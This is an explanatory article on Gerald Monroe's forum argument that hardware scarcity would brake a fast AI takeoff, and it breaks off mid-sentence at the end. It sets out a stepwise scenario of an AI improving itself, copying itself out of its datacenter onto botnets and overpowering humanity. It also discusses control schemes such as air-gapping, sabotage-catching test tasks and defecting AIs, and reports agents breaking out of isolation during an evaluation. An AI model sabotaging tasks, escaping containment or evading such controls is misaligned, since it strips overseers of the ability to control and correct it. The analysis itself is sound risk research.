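# Gerald Monroe on compute and hardware limits as a brake on fast AI takeoff

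## Monroe's position and the fast takeoff it opposes

Gerald Monroe is a commenter on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI for years. Monroe holds that an AI clearly better than the best humans will need so much specialised hardware that it can run in only a few places, and therefore cannot spread unseen or seize power suddenly. Monroe still expects very capable AI to arrive, and wants it to.

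### The fast-takeoff scenario

A fast takeoff, or "foom", is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. The idea grows out of a difference between software and hardware. A chip factory takes years to build, while a programmer can change a training method in an afternoon and may know by the next morning whether it helped. Suppose the programmer is an AI, working around the clock in many copies. Progress in software might then stop waiting for people at all. The usual story runs like this:

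1. A company trains an AGI, an AI that matches humans at most tasks, AI research among them. It does so in a large datacenter, so nothing unusual about hardware has to be true yet.
2. The AGI goes to work on its own software. It finds methods with greater algorithmic efficiency, meaning more ability from a fixed amount of computing, and its improved successor finds better ones still. For this to take days, new hardware has to be unnecessary. The gains must come from chips the company already owns.
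3. The AI becomes an ASI, one that clearly surpasses the best humans, and it is still running on those same chips. This requires what AI writers call an overhang: the existing machines could have supported far more ability all along, had anyone known the right algorithms.
4. The ASI copies itself out of the datacenter and onto ordinary computers, until nobody can switch it off. Now suitable hardware has to be plentiful. Either powerful chips are everywhere, or better algorithms have shrunk the AI until an office machine will do.
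5. It overpowers humanity. A lead large enough for that goes by the name of decisive strategic advantage. The ASI must stay ahead of every AI that humans still control, which is much easier if it can find computers wherever it likes.

Monroe largely accepts the early steps of the fast takeoff scenario. Monroe doubts that the same hardware could keep supporting more ability, and doubts even more that the resulting system could fit on much weaker hardware. On the EA Forum, Monroe complained that the whole case for AI ruin "essentially rests on optimizations that may not be possible".

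Proponents of a fast takeoff differ widely on how fast it would be. In the most extreme versions, the AI gains four or more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the first few days. In milder forecasts on LessWrong, people and AI systems together gain perhaps two orders of magnitude over six to twelve months, after which slow and expensive hardware changes limit further progress. Anyone who accepts the milder forecast already accepts part of Monroe's argument, that hardware ends up setting the pace. But a gain of two orders of magnitude in a year would still be startling, and it would still be unclear whether the AI could get out of its datacenter.

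Speed matters because engineers normally learn from failures. If an AI passes from manageable to unstoppable within a week, they get only one attempt at making it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of this worry, emphasized the same problem in his March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He was responding to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote that the key issue is what happens once AI is smarter than humans, and that nobody can calculate in advance when the important thresholds will come. Monroe thinks engineers can say something useful about at least one of those thresholds, the amount of equipment such an AI would need.

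### Compute, memory and two kinds of chip

Compute means the processing power, or the total number of calculations, used to train or run an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. People measure training runs in total FLOP and chips in FLOP per second.

Training builds a model from data by adjusting a very large collection of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. Inference is running the finished model. The difference matters for the escape story because an AI that has just copied itself somewhere is already trained, so at first it only needs enough hardware for inference. To train a better successor, it would need a good deal more.

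Memory is usually the first obstacle to inference. A chip needs quick access to the weights because it uses nearly all of them repeatedly as it produces an answer (some designs use only a fraction at each step, but they still have to store the rest). A comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses the example of a model with 175 billion weights at 16 bits each. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 350 gigabytes. Holding it takes five H100s, Nvidia's main datacenter chip of 2023, with 80 GB of memory each. It would take fifteen RTX 4090s, a graphics card (GPU) for home computers with 24 GB, or forty-four of the older RTX 2070s, which have 8 GB.

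Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the model to 87.5 GB. The number of GPUs needed to hold it falls to two H100s, four RTX 4090s or eleven RTX 2070s, with no change to the GPUs themselves. A small change of this kind is uncontroversial, and the dispute about Monroe's argument is largely about how far such changes can reduce the hardware needed.

The two kinds of chip are closer in raw speed than one might expect. The same comment gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, then halves it to about 990 trillion, which is about twelve times the RTX 4090's roughly 83 trillion. The gap narrows further when both chips do the same type of arithmetic. Besides having less memory, home computers are connected only by the ordinary internet, whereas datacenter operators join their chips with very fast links that let a group of them work on one model almost as a single machine.

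The best models have grown since 2023. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running collection of notes on LessWrong, estimated that the largest flagship models of late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, probably had several trillion parameters. Such models need several terabytes of memory within one tightly linked group of chips if they are to run efficiently. Nesov puts the Google and Amazon systems that probably run them at 8 and 6 terabytes, against 0.6 to 1.4 for Nvidia's systems from the H100 to the B200. Six terabytes is the memory of 250 RTX 4090s. (Serving all the customers of such a model takes hundreds of megawatts of these systems, but an escaped AI would have no customers, and one group would be enough for it to exist.)

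Those figures partly support Monroe. They show how much hardware companies choose to use for the best models they can build, but Monroe's argument depends on the minimum hardware that can run a given level of ability, whatever the algorithm. Nobody has measured that minimum for AGI, and estimates differ wildly. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, called 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, about what one RTX 4090 can do, a very conservative upper bound. Monroe proposed, for the sake of argument, that an ASI needs at least 10,000 H100s.

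### Where Monroe makes the argument

Monroe's view is spread across forum comments, most of them replies to other people, and not all of them carry a name. Monroe's name does appear on an EA Forum profile, which lists 65 comments and a karma of −69. Karma is the running total of readers' votes, so readers there disliked the comments more than they liked them, though the votes are little evidence of whether the comments are right. Monroe's name also appears on an answer to a February 2023 LessWrong question that asked whether the site is wrong about AI.

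The fullest versions of the hardware argument appear in two longer discussions from 2023. One is the comment thread under Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the EA Forum's September debate on whether to pause AI development. The other is a December thread on LessWrong. The surviving copies of both lack usernames, so the attribution to Monroe is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The figure of 10,000 H100s appears in both the September thread and Monroe's profile. In one of the named comments, Monroe addresses a LessWrong user, Max, who had estimated that a single gaming card could host an AI with human-level reasoning, and the December thread mentions a Max H and much the same estimate. Monroe's main opponent in the December thread is probably Vladimir Nesov, which is also an inference.

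The hardware commenter in the December 2023 thread reports working as a generalist on "inference stacks", the layers of software and equipment that run finished models, and having friends at the leading laboratories. Someone in that job spends the day on memory limits and delays between chips, which very likely shapes their expectations. The comments under Monroe's name are similarly practical. Monroe would make a surgical robot safe by fixing it to a mount, restricting its network links and adding electromechanical interlocks like those long used to protect people from radiation equipment, so that it could kill at most one person, the patient.

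### Monroe's case for building AI quickly

Monroe's argument about hardware limits does not come from scepticism about AI. Monroe already counts GPT-4 as general, though less so than a person, because it sometimes gets new tasks right. Monroe also doesn't think the hardware barrier is permanent. When someone predicted that efficient chips would put advanced AI within everyone's reach, Monroe agreed that this could happen eventually, and guessed that it would take about 30 years if Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years) continues. The guess fits the premise of 10,000 H100s, since fitting that much computing power into one device would take a little over thirteen doublings, or about 27 years. Monroe adds that progress may well be slower, because manufacturers still make chips by projecting light onto flat surfaces and have no true three-dimensional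 method.

Monroe wants developers to build powerful and reliable AI "immediately, as fast as feasible", reasoning that if whoever wins the race ends up owning the planet, the effort should be in proportion to the stakes. Readers are also likely to confuse Monroe with people who want to slow AI down, because Monroe proposes tracking and restricting chips, as they often do.

Part of the reasoning is economic. Monroe estimates OpenAI's revenue at about $1 billion a month from a model that cost $68 million to train, assumes a 10 percent profit margin, and calculates a return of more than 100 percent a year. Those numbers actually give a yearly profit of $1.2 billion, nearly eighteen times the training cost, and the return would exceed 100 percent even with a tenth of the revenue. The margin is less certain than the revenue, because a company that spends everything it earns on computing and its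 next model makes no profit.

If the return is high, though, the rest of the argument follows fairly naturally. A society with fewer scruples about AI gets richer, buys more hardware with the proceeds and owns a growing share of the world. Its rivals then have to drop their scruples to keep up. Monroe argues that if only some countries agree to hold back, they free the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to supply everyone else. If all countries agree, he expects them to cheat, with the US government never auditing its secret laboratories and China never checking anything.

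In the thread under *AI pause will likely backfire*, the commenter who is probably Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful technology, profitable or militarily useful in the short term, that the world had effectively banned in the last 150 years. An opponent named human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was quite what the challenger had in mind. Monroe gives a reasonable answer to such cases on the EA Forum, arguing that the technologies people have left alone offered small, distant payoffs and heavy losses for any mistake. CFCs fit that description badly, since industry was making good money from them. But industry also had substitutes for CFCs, and it is hard to think of a substitute for AI.

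Monroe's argument about risk seems weaker to me than the one about competition, if only because it depends on an analogy that fails at the important point.

Monroe compares the decision to build AI to a patient's decision to have a bone marrow transplant, which kills as many as 66 percent of patients but is the rational choice when refusing it means certain death. But Monroe gives no reason to think that a civilisation that waits a few decades for AI faces certain death. Monroe also argues that nobody has an AGI to test, so he would judge it by the record of technology as a whole, which is good, rather than assume in advance that it belongs with self-replicating bioweapons. Someone worried about takeoff will reply that almost nothing in that record could make its own plans.

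Monroe and the other side disagree less about tracking hardware than the tone of their exchanges suggests. David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) proposed that every country pass laws that, starting in 2025, would ban AI systems larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed them. In the comments, Manheim defended tracking compute as necessary for this. Monroe supports tracking compute but opposes the ban.

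Dropping the ban would allow rapid development, which multiplies the chips whose scarcity is supposed to keep everyone safe. A commenter in the December 2023 thread illustrated the problem by saying that nobody could plan to control nuclear weapons if every corner drugstore sold plutonium. The same commenter expected Nvidia to build 2 million more H100s in 2024, enough for 200 superhuman AIs on Monroe's premise that each needs 10,000. Monroe's argument therefore depends less on how many chips exist than on who knows where they are, and Monroe calls for speed while also demanding that the hardware stay in known datacenters.

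## Why Monroe expects advanced AI to need a datacenter

Keeping AI hardware in known datacenters is useful only if advanced AI needs a datacenter. Monroe argues that it does, because an ASI would need thousands of datacenter chips just to run, and ordinary computers on the internet exchange data too slowly to replace them. In the December 2023 thread, Monroe also estimates the cost of training and predicts that future models may run well only on chips that nobody has at home.

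### Training a model

The hardware commenter in the thread works out what it would take to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a size the commenter calls "maybe dangerous". The answer is 166,000 H100s running for 30 days, at a cost of $4.1 billion for the chips alone. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so each chip has to manage

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (166,000 × 2.6 million) ≈ 230 trillion FLOP per second.

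Earlier in the thread, the commenter said the same run would take about 2 million H100s for a month. That works out to 19 trillion FLOP per second for each H100, a twelfth of the later speed.

The difference comes from numerical precision. The earlier figure assumes FP32, a format that uses 32 bits for every number. The later one is consistent with TF32, in which Nvidia's chips round numbers before multiplying them so that they can use much faster circuits. The commenter thought training needed at least this much precision, and assumed that other bottlenecks, such as memory, would limit the chips to about 30 percent of their top speed.

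The commenter's opponent considered even TF32 out of date. The company Mosaic had trained a model with 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, using a method that would take 512 H100s about 11.6 days in BF16, a 16-bit format. Each chip would average about 460 trillion FLOP per second. The opponent calculated that, at that rate, 15,000 H100s could finish the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 150 days, for $300–700 million at a rent of $2 to $5 per chip-hour.

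The correction has errors of its own. At 460 trillion FLOP per second the run takes 168 days, and the cost is further off. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, converts training compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. The opponent put it at about 25 percent of a quoted peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second, while Epoch AI uses a peak of 989 trillion, which would make it 47 percent. Either way, the chip does 460 trillion operations per second, and the run takes about 60 million chip-hours and costs $120–300 million in rent. The opponent warned that utilisation would probably fall at this scale, but it would have to fall by more than half to justify the higher figure.

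| Estimate for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | H100s | Time | FLOP per second per chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware commenter, FP32 | 2 million | 1 month | 19 trillion | Not given |
| Hardware commenter, TF32 | 166,000 | 30 days | 230 trillion | $4.1 billion to buy |
| Opponent, BF16 | 15,000 | 150 days | 460 trillion | $300–700 million to rent |
| Opponent's inputs, recalculated | 15,000 | 168 days | 460 trillion | $120–300 million to rent |

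Most of the gap in cost comes from renting instead of buying. The $4.1 billion is the price of buying every chip outright, all charged to a single month's work as if the chips had no value afterward. Renting the same 166,000 chips for that month would cost roughly $240–600 million, and doubling their speed would halve that. Renting so many chips is a little harder than the opponent's price suggests, though. Epoch AI reports that cloud companies often let customers reserve hundreds or low thousands of chips, whereas laboratories that want tens of thousands increasingly buy them and wait about half a year for delivery.

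Monroe's opponent was right about precision. He or she cited an October 2023 experiment in which researchers trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with 6-bit numbers and lost almost no quality. Monroe agreed that the method should work at any scale, but noted that chips would still need some high-precision circuits. Developers have since kept moving to lower-precision formats as new hardware supports them.

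Even by the corrected estimate, the training run would need a datacenter, because 15,000 H100s won't fit anywhere else. The commenter also expected an ASI to take orders of magnitude more compute, plus more for the failed designs that developers would have to try first. These compute requirements would hold back an escaped AI only if it tried to train a successor.

### Running the finished model

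Monroe asks whether escape would still be a worry if running an ASI took at least 10,000 H100s. In this hypothetical, an ASI must have most human abilities and achieve at least 10 percent more expected value than the best living human on most tasks. The 10,000 chips are the minimum for the best model that anyone could develop in 99.9 percent of possible futures. They would have 800 terabytes of memory and draw about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling and the building's other power use.

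Monroe suspects the number may even be too low. Beating the best humans at nearly everything means searching a very broad range of strategies, and small gains at the top can take a lot of computing. Monroe's example is the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in predicting customers' film ratings. Winning it took almost three years and a combination of hundreds of models. But people's ratings are partly random, so no amount of computing could have predicted them perfectly, and it is unclear how many human tasks have the same limit.

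Monroe also argues that nobody is likely to find a drastically more efficient algorithm, because the search is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Monroe compares success to guessing a 1,024-bit cryptographic key on the first try. The comparison is poor because a wrong key doesn't show how close it was, whereas researchers can see in tests that an algorithm is slightly better and build on it. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and there is no particular reason to think that designing an ASI is one of them.

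A LessWrong commenter with views very similar to Monroe's reached similar numbers by a more promising route. The commenter put GPT-4 at about 128 H100s and human-level performance at around 1,000, and noted that ability seems to grow with the logarithm of compute. If so, each equal improvement multiplies the hardware needed by the same factor. Going from 128 to 1,000 H100s is nearly an eightfold increase, so another improvement of the same size would take about 8,000.

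The weak point in this reasoning is the starting figure of 128 chips. A company with many customers uses far more chips than one copy of its model needs. The opponent in the December 2023 thread cited research suggesting that a model of GPT-4's size might run on one or two H200s, a later Nvidia chip with 141 GB of memory. If the starting figure is two chips, the same reasoning gives a total of about 120 chips.

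A reader on the EA Forum also objected to the premise, arguing that human brains run on about 10 watts, so it would be surprising if a further 10 percent of performance took orders of magnitude more energy or space. The objection shows that the premise describes one kind of machine and is not a law of nature. No existing system clearly meets Monroe's definition of an ASI, so nobody can measure how many chips one needs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its research, reports that in November 2026 the institute tried six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

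### Why a million home computers might not be enough

If the 10,000 H100s are necessary, an escaped ASI might try to replace them with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Monroe grants that a botnet of a million consumer GPUs would have enough raw compute, but says it would fail because each GPU would sit idle while it waited for data from the others.

Even inside a datacenter, chips can spend most of their time waiting for data. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one step takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but fetching the weights from the chips' own memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.2 percent of the time. Datacenters reduce this waste by handling many requests at once, using each fetched weight for all of them. Their chips are also connected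 by links that carry around 1 terabyte per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a typical home connection uploads 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second, which is over 130,000 times slower than those links.

How much this matters depends on how the botnet divides the model. A model with 72 billion 16-bit weights takes up 144 GB, which fills the memory of at least eighteen RTX 2070s. If each computer holds a few consecutive layers, it only has to pass on the output of its last layer. For a layer 8,192 numbers wide, that is about 16 kilobytes per token (a word or part of a word), which a home connection can upload in 2 milliseconds. Distance causes more delay than upload speed. If it adds 40 milliseconds to every transfer, the network adds about three-quarters of a second per token, and at least seventeen of the eighteen GPUs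 are idle at any moment.

So Monroe is right about the waiting, but the botnet could still be useful for working on many pieces of text at once, with each GPU handling a different one. The upload speed would then allow up to about 450 tokens per second in total, though any single piece of text would still be generated at only about one token per second.

The problem is much worse for the ASI that Monroe has in mind. A model that actually filled 800 terabytes would need 100,000 of the same GPUs, and a token would take over an hour to pass through them one after another. Some designs would be much faster because they skip most of the GPUs at each step. The strength of Monroe's argument depends on whether the 10,000 H100s hold one enormous model or thousands of copies of a smaller one. It is strong against the enormous model but weak against the copies, because they can work separately and send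 each other ordinary text, for which a home connection is plenty.

### What people have trained over the internet

Training seems even less suited to slow connections, because in the simplest method every computer has to share its changes to the whole model after every step. Epoch AI calculates that over a 60-megabit connection, each exchange for a 671-billion-parameter model would take about 8 days, and the full training run would take 5,000 years.

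Researchers have found ways around most of this. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before sharing anything. The sites can also send only the largest changes, rounded to very few bits, and save the rest for later.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined these methods to train *Covenant-72B*, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants at a time contributed to each update, and anyone with the right equipment could join or leave. Their computers trained for 20 minutes, then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange changes to the model, compressed more than 146-fold, over connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. The chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent in an earlier project, INTELLECT-1, whose model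 had only 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6. Meta's model was trained in a datacenter on nearly twice as many tokens, but it is older, released in 2023.

This seriously weakens the general claim that the internet is too slow. It weakens Monroe's claim about a botnet less, because each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia datacenter chips with 180 GB of memory each. Every site could therefore hold the whole model, which a home computer can't do.

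Projects that split a model between weaker machines are closer to the botnet, and much smaller. Epoch AI describes how the company Pluralis compressed the data passing between layers up to a hundredfold and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, then trained one with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers. In another project, INTELLECT-2, over 800 machines generated practice answers for a model with 32 billion parameters. Generating answers needs little communication between machines, so it is easy to spread across many of them, as running separate copies of an AI would be.

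Adding machines also makes training less efficient. With DiLoCo, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates to a sixfold loss at 10,000 sites. Extending the trend to a million sites gives about a fifteenfold loss, although nobody has tried anything like it.

Gathering the machines may be even harder. The largest volunteer computing project ever, folding@home, peaked at 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, about a quarter of the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but were still roughly 1,000 times smaller. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that anyone outside the big companies will gather enough compute for it this decade.

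Big companies can also spread their training across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training across distant datacenters with less bandwidth. Monroe's "datacenter" may therefore be several datacenters, but all of them would be large and easy to find.

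### Chips that only some models can use

The hardware commenter in the December 2023 thread expected the gap between datacenters and home computers to widen. The main example is irregular sparsity. Many weights in a trained network contribute almost nothing, so a chip could save time by skipping them. But GPUs are fast because they process numbers in regular blocks, and these weights are scattered throughout the network. A chip with circuits for skipping them one by one could run a far larger model at a useful speed. If only a few datacenters had such chips, the model would be "trapped" there. The commenter thought the wrong hardware could be thousands of times slower, and that new models might make all existing chips obsolete several times over.

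Specialised AI chips now power every frontier product, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The chips are also improving in ways that raw speed doesn't capture. Epoch AI found that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

But no improvement so far looks like a factor of thousands. From the H100 to the B200, memory grew from 80 to 180 GB and memory bandwidth from 3.35 to 8 terabytes per second, both a little more than double. The B200 can also do 4-bit arithmetic at 9,000 trillion operations per second, about four and a half times the H100's 8-bit speed. An older chip with enough memory would still run a new model, but more slowly.

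The links between chips may do more to confine models to datacenters than the chips themselves. Nesov expects OpenAI to need NVL576, a planned Nvidia system that joins far more chips than current ones, to serve the next size of flagship model to all its users. Google and Anthropic can do so earlier with Google's Ironwood chips. This limit applies to serving customers rather than running a single copy.

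### The hardware behind current models

Training runs have already passed the size discussed in the December 2023 thread. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

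A datacenter costs far more than any single training run. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle datacenter cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 is now larger. By Nesov's rule of thumb, an H100 performs about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a month in training, so New Carlisle could finish the thread's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in a little over four days. It also has enough capacity to run 70 of Monroe's ASIs.

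Running a model takes much less. In a test described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a single B200 server ran GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, at up to 500 tokens per second for each user. Even for the larger flagship models of late 2025, matching the memory of the systems that Nesov thinks ran them would take only 75 to 100 H100s, about 1 percent of the number in Monroe's premise. Companies also have good reason to reduce that number. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage of computing for AI agents and says this may lead companies to put more effort into serving models efficiently.

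## How scarce hardware is supposed to prevent a sudden takeover

If an ASI does need thousands of datacenter chips, Monroe expects their scarcity to protect people, because they could inspect every machine able to host an ASI and keep most of the world's compute working for humans. The hardware commenter in the December 2023 thread adds that people would have time to react, because even an ASI must build and test new technology before using it.

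### Keeping the chips in known places

Monroe wants developers to build AGI and ASI but to centralise the hardware in known locations, with plans of every power source and network link on file. Laboratories with models above a certain scale would also air-gap their machines, keeping them disconnected from outside networks. If an AI misbehaved, people would know which building to go to. An AI that copied itself to outside computers would find only what Monroe calls "a worthless desert of inhospitable computers".

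Similar LessWrong comments add practical details. The commenter who put GPT-4 at 128 H100s proposes that datacenters report which major model they are running and how much power it draws, keep different models in separate cages, and put the shutoff breakers within easy reach. Manufacturers would make ordinary graphics cards without the circuits that join many cards into a cluster. If investigators traced an attack to a rack, every other datacenter could ban the model running on it. Another comment suggests sending inspectors with a paper list to plug a monitor and keyboard into each cluster, which makes sense if the AI might have tampered with the network.

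Monroe's opponent in the December 2023 thread replied that an AI could do great harm without leaving its building. It could set up a company that designs combat robots, or develop a much smaller AI for someone else to run. On this view, containing the AI achieves little if it can still make dangerous discoveries and pass them on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

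Monroe's answer is to restrict what the AI can reach and what it knows. For example, GPT-4 on a local machine with a text terminal can only put text on the terminal. Monroe would split a big job, such as designing an airliner, among temporary copies with no memory of earlier steps, and give each copy thousands of test tasks that look just like the real one. If a model sabotages one task in a thousand at random, and checkers recognise sabotage when they see it, 5,000 test tasks would have a 99.3 percent chance of exposing the model.

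That condition is doubtful when the design is better than anything the checkers could produce themselves. A commenter who had led a team building such divided systems at Google said that they are hard to get right even with a few dozen well-understood parts and no adversary. The commenter doubted that anyone could know such a scheme worked before it failed to catch a rogue AI, and would consider success a partial solution to the alignment problem. Scarce hardware makes this kind of supervision easier to organise but does not ensure that it works.

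### What chip controls have achieved so far

The December 2023 thread's comparison with plutonium in drugstores implies a date after which hardware controls stop working. The hardware commenter suggested estimating that date from the number of chips sold. On the commenter's first, slow estimate of training speed, the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 could train 12 "maybe dangerous" models a year. At the opponent's more realistic speed, they could train about 290 a year, so by the commenter's own method the date was much closer than it had seemed.

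Large training runs are easy to notice. When a run on 1,000 chips still counted as large, Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, told Rob Wiblin in *On the compute governance era and what has to come after* that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. Running a finished model is harder to spot. Matching the memory used to run a late-2025 flagship model takes 75 to 100 H100s, so an escaped copy might not show up in a register of thousand-chip orders.

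Some supporters of a ban on AI research would therefore set the limit far lower. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they propose making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They admit that this would hamper a few people with interesting projects. Even eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough to hold the 744 billion weights of the open model GLM-5 at 4 bits each.

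The best test of chip tracking so far is the American effort to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and it has gone rather badly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Moonshot said trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the time, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The US government says Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar Nvidia from selling to Chinese firms, and rented computing time from foreign clouds, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Moonshot then published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

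A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A location check could time a chip's replies to a server at a known address. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of under 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. This check would not have identified the customer using Nvidia chips at an ordinary commercial datacenter in Johor, Malaysia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated the chips on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba.

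A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is aimed at this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, wants to stop companies from getting around restrictions on chip shipments by using the chips remotely in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in datacenters that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there might end up elsewhere, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

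This is closer to what Monroe wants, since datacenter operators now have a legal reason to find out who their customers are. But the rule depends on customers' nationality, so an escaped AI renting chips through an American front company might not trigger it. Monroe also expects governments to cheat on any agreement to pause AI, and it's hard to see why they would be honest about an international register of datacenters.

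### Who has more compute

Monroe argues that the register need not be perfect. Even if AIs sometimes escape, the situation is stable as long as humans control most of the hardware and the escaped models are only slightly more efficient than the ones working for people. Humans would hunt down the escaped models that caused trouble, and the rest would be fugitives selling their services in a grey market.

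A rough way to check this is to multiply each side's share of compute by its efficiency. Say humans control 99 percent of the world's compute and escaped AIs control 1 percent. If the escaped AIs get twice as much ability from each chip, they lose badly, 99 to 2. They draw level when they are 99 times as efficient. At 10,000 times, an improvement that Monroe says people can't live in fear of without evidence, the escaped AIs lead 10,000 to 99, or about 101 to 1.

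An escaped AI will probably be no more efficient at first than the laboratory's own copy of it. If it has 1 percent of the compute and has to find better algorithms by experiment, the AIs on the human side should usually find them first. This is a strong point in Monroe's argument, and it holds for any early escape, but it fails if the AI does the research on the laboratory's chips before it escapes and keeps the results to itself.

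The calculation also assumes that all the AIs on human-controlled hardware stay on the human side. If a tenth of them defected, the split would be about 89 to 11, and the escaped AIs would need to be only eight times as efficient to match the human side. To guard against this, Monroe would build combat drones with simple controllers that don't understand language, so that no enemy could persuade them to abandon a mission. Filters would remove any pleas from the enemy before they reached the planning systems.

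Monroe also doubts that a big lead in intelligence would win the war. Monroe writes that "Superintelligence saturates," because a simple, reliable stealth drone is almost as good as anything an ASI could design. Monroe calls this an assumption, and it is more plausible for drones than for some other weapons. An attacker who releases an engineered disease, for example, doesn't have to outproduce the defenders, who may need to protect everybody.

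### Prototypes and Amdahl's law

A large efficiency lead would also matter less if it took years to turn into weapons or factories. In the December 2023 thread, the hardware commenter argues that engineers learn by building and testing successive prototypes, and that no human has ever skipped a generation of technology by thought alone. On this view, an ASI would also have to develop each generation, wait while people used it at scale, and learn from rare faults that show up only in use. The commenter guesses that an ASI would be perhaps 10 times faster than humans, "not millions", citing Amdahl's law.

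Amdahl's law comes from computing, and gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a new robot takes 100 weeks to develop, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 spent building and testing. An ASI that thinks a million times faster does the thinking in 54 seconds. The building and testing still take 10 weeks, so the whole project is only 10 times faster.

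The maximum speedup depends almost entirely on the share of physical work. The limit is 2 times if half the work is physical and 100 times if 1 percent is. The ASI might also speed up the physical work, say by running many tests at once. Cutting the 10 weeks of physical work to two would make the project 50 times faster. The commenter's own guess that development cycles would shrink from one to two years to some weeks leaves a similar range. The gain is about tenfold if one year becomes five weeks, and 52-fold if two years become two weeks.

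The opponent expected the physical share to shrink. Humans build prototypes because it is quicker and cheaper than thinking for a very long time, but an AI that thinks much faster could run the equivalent of centuries of simulation before each prototype, then build in a great deal of redundancy in case the simulation was wrong. As an example of what simulation can do, the opponent cited AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of far more proteins than anyone could observe directly. In the robot example, replacing nine out of ten weeks of testing with simulation would raise the limit on the speedup from 10 times to 100.

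The commenter did not believe simulations would be good enough. A humanoid robot designed entirely in simulation would probably fail to move at all, and rival robots in a real battle would find tactics nobody had thought to simulate. The commenter said protein engineers still had to make and test their molecules, and that hundreds failed for each one that worked.

The commenter is probably right about robots, at least the early generations. But as the opponent pointed out, fast thinking helps most directly with theory and software, which need no workshop, and an AI hoping to run on fewer chips would want better software first.

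The thread also contains a more general argument against the whole scenario. The commenter listed four things that it needs:

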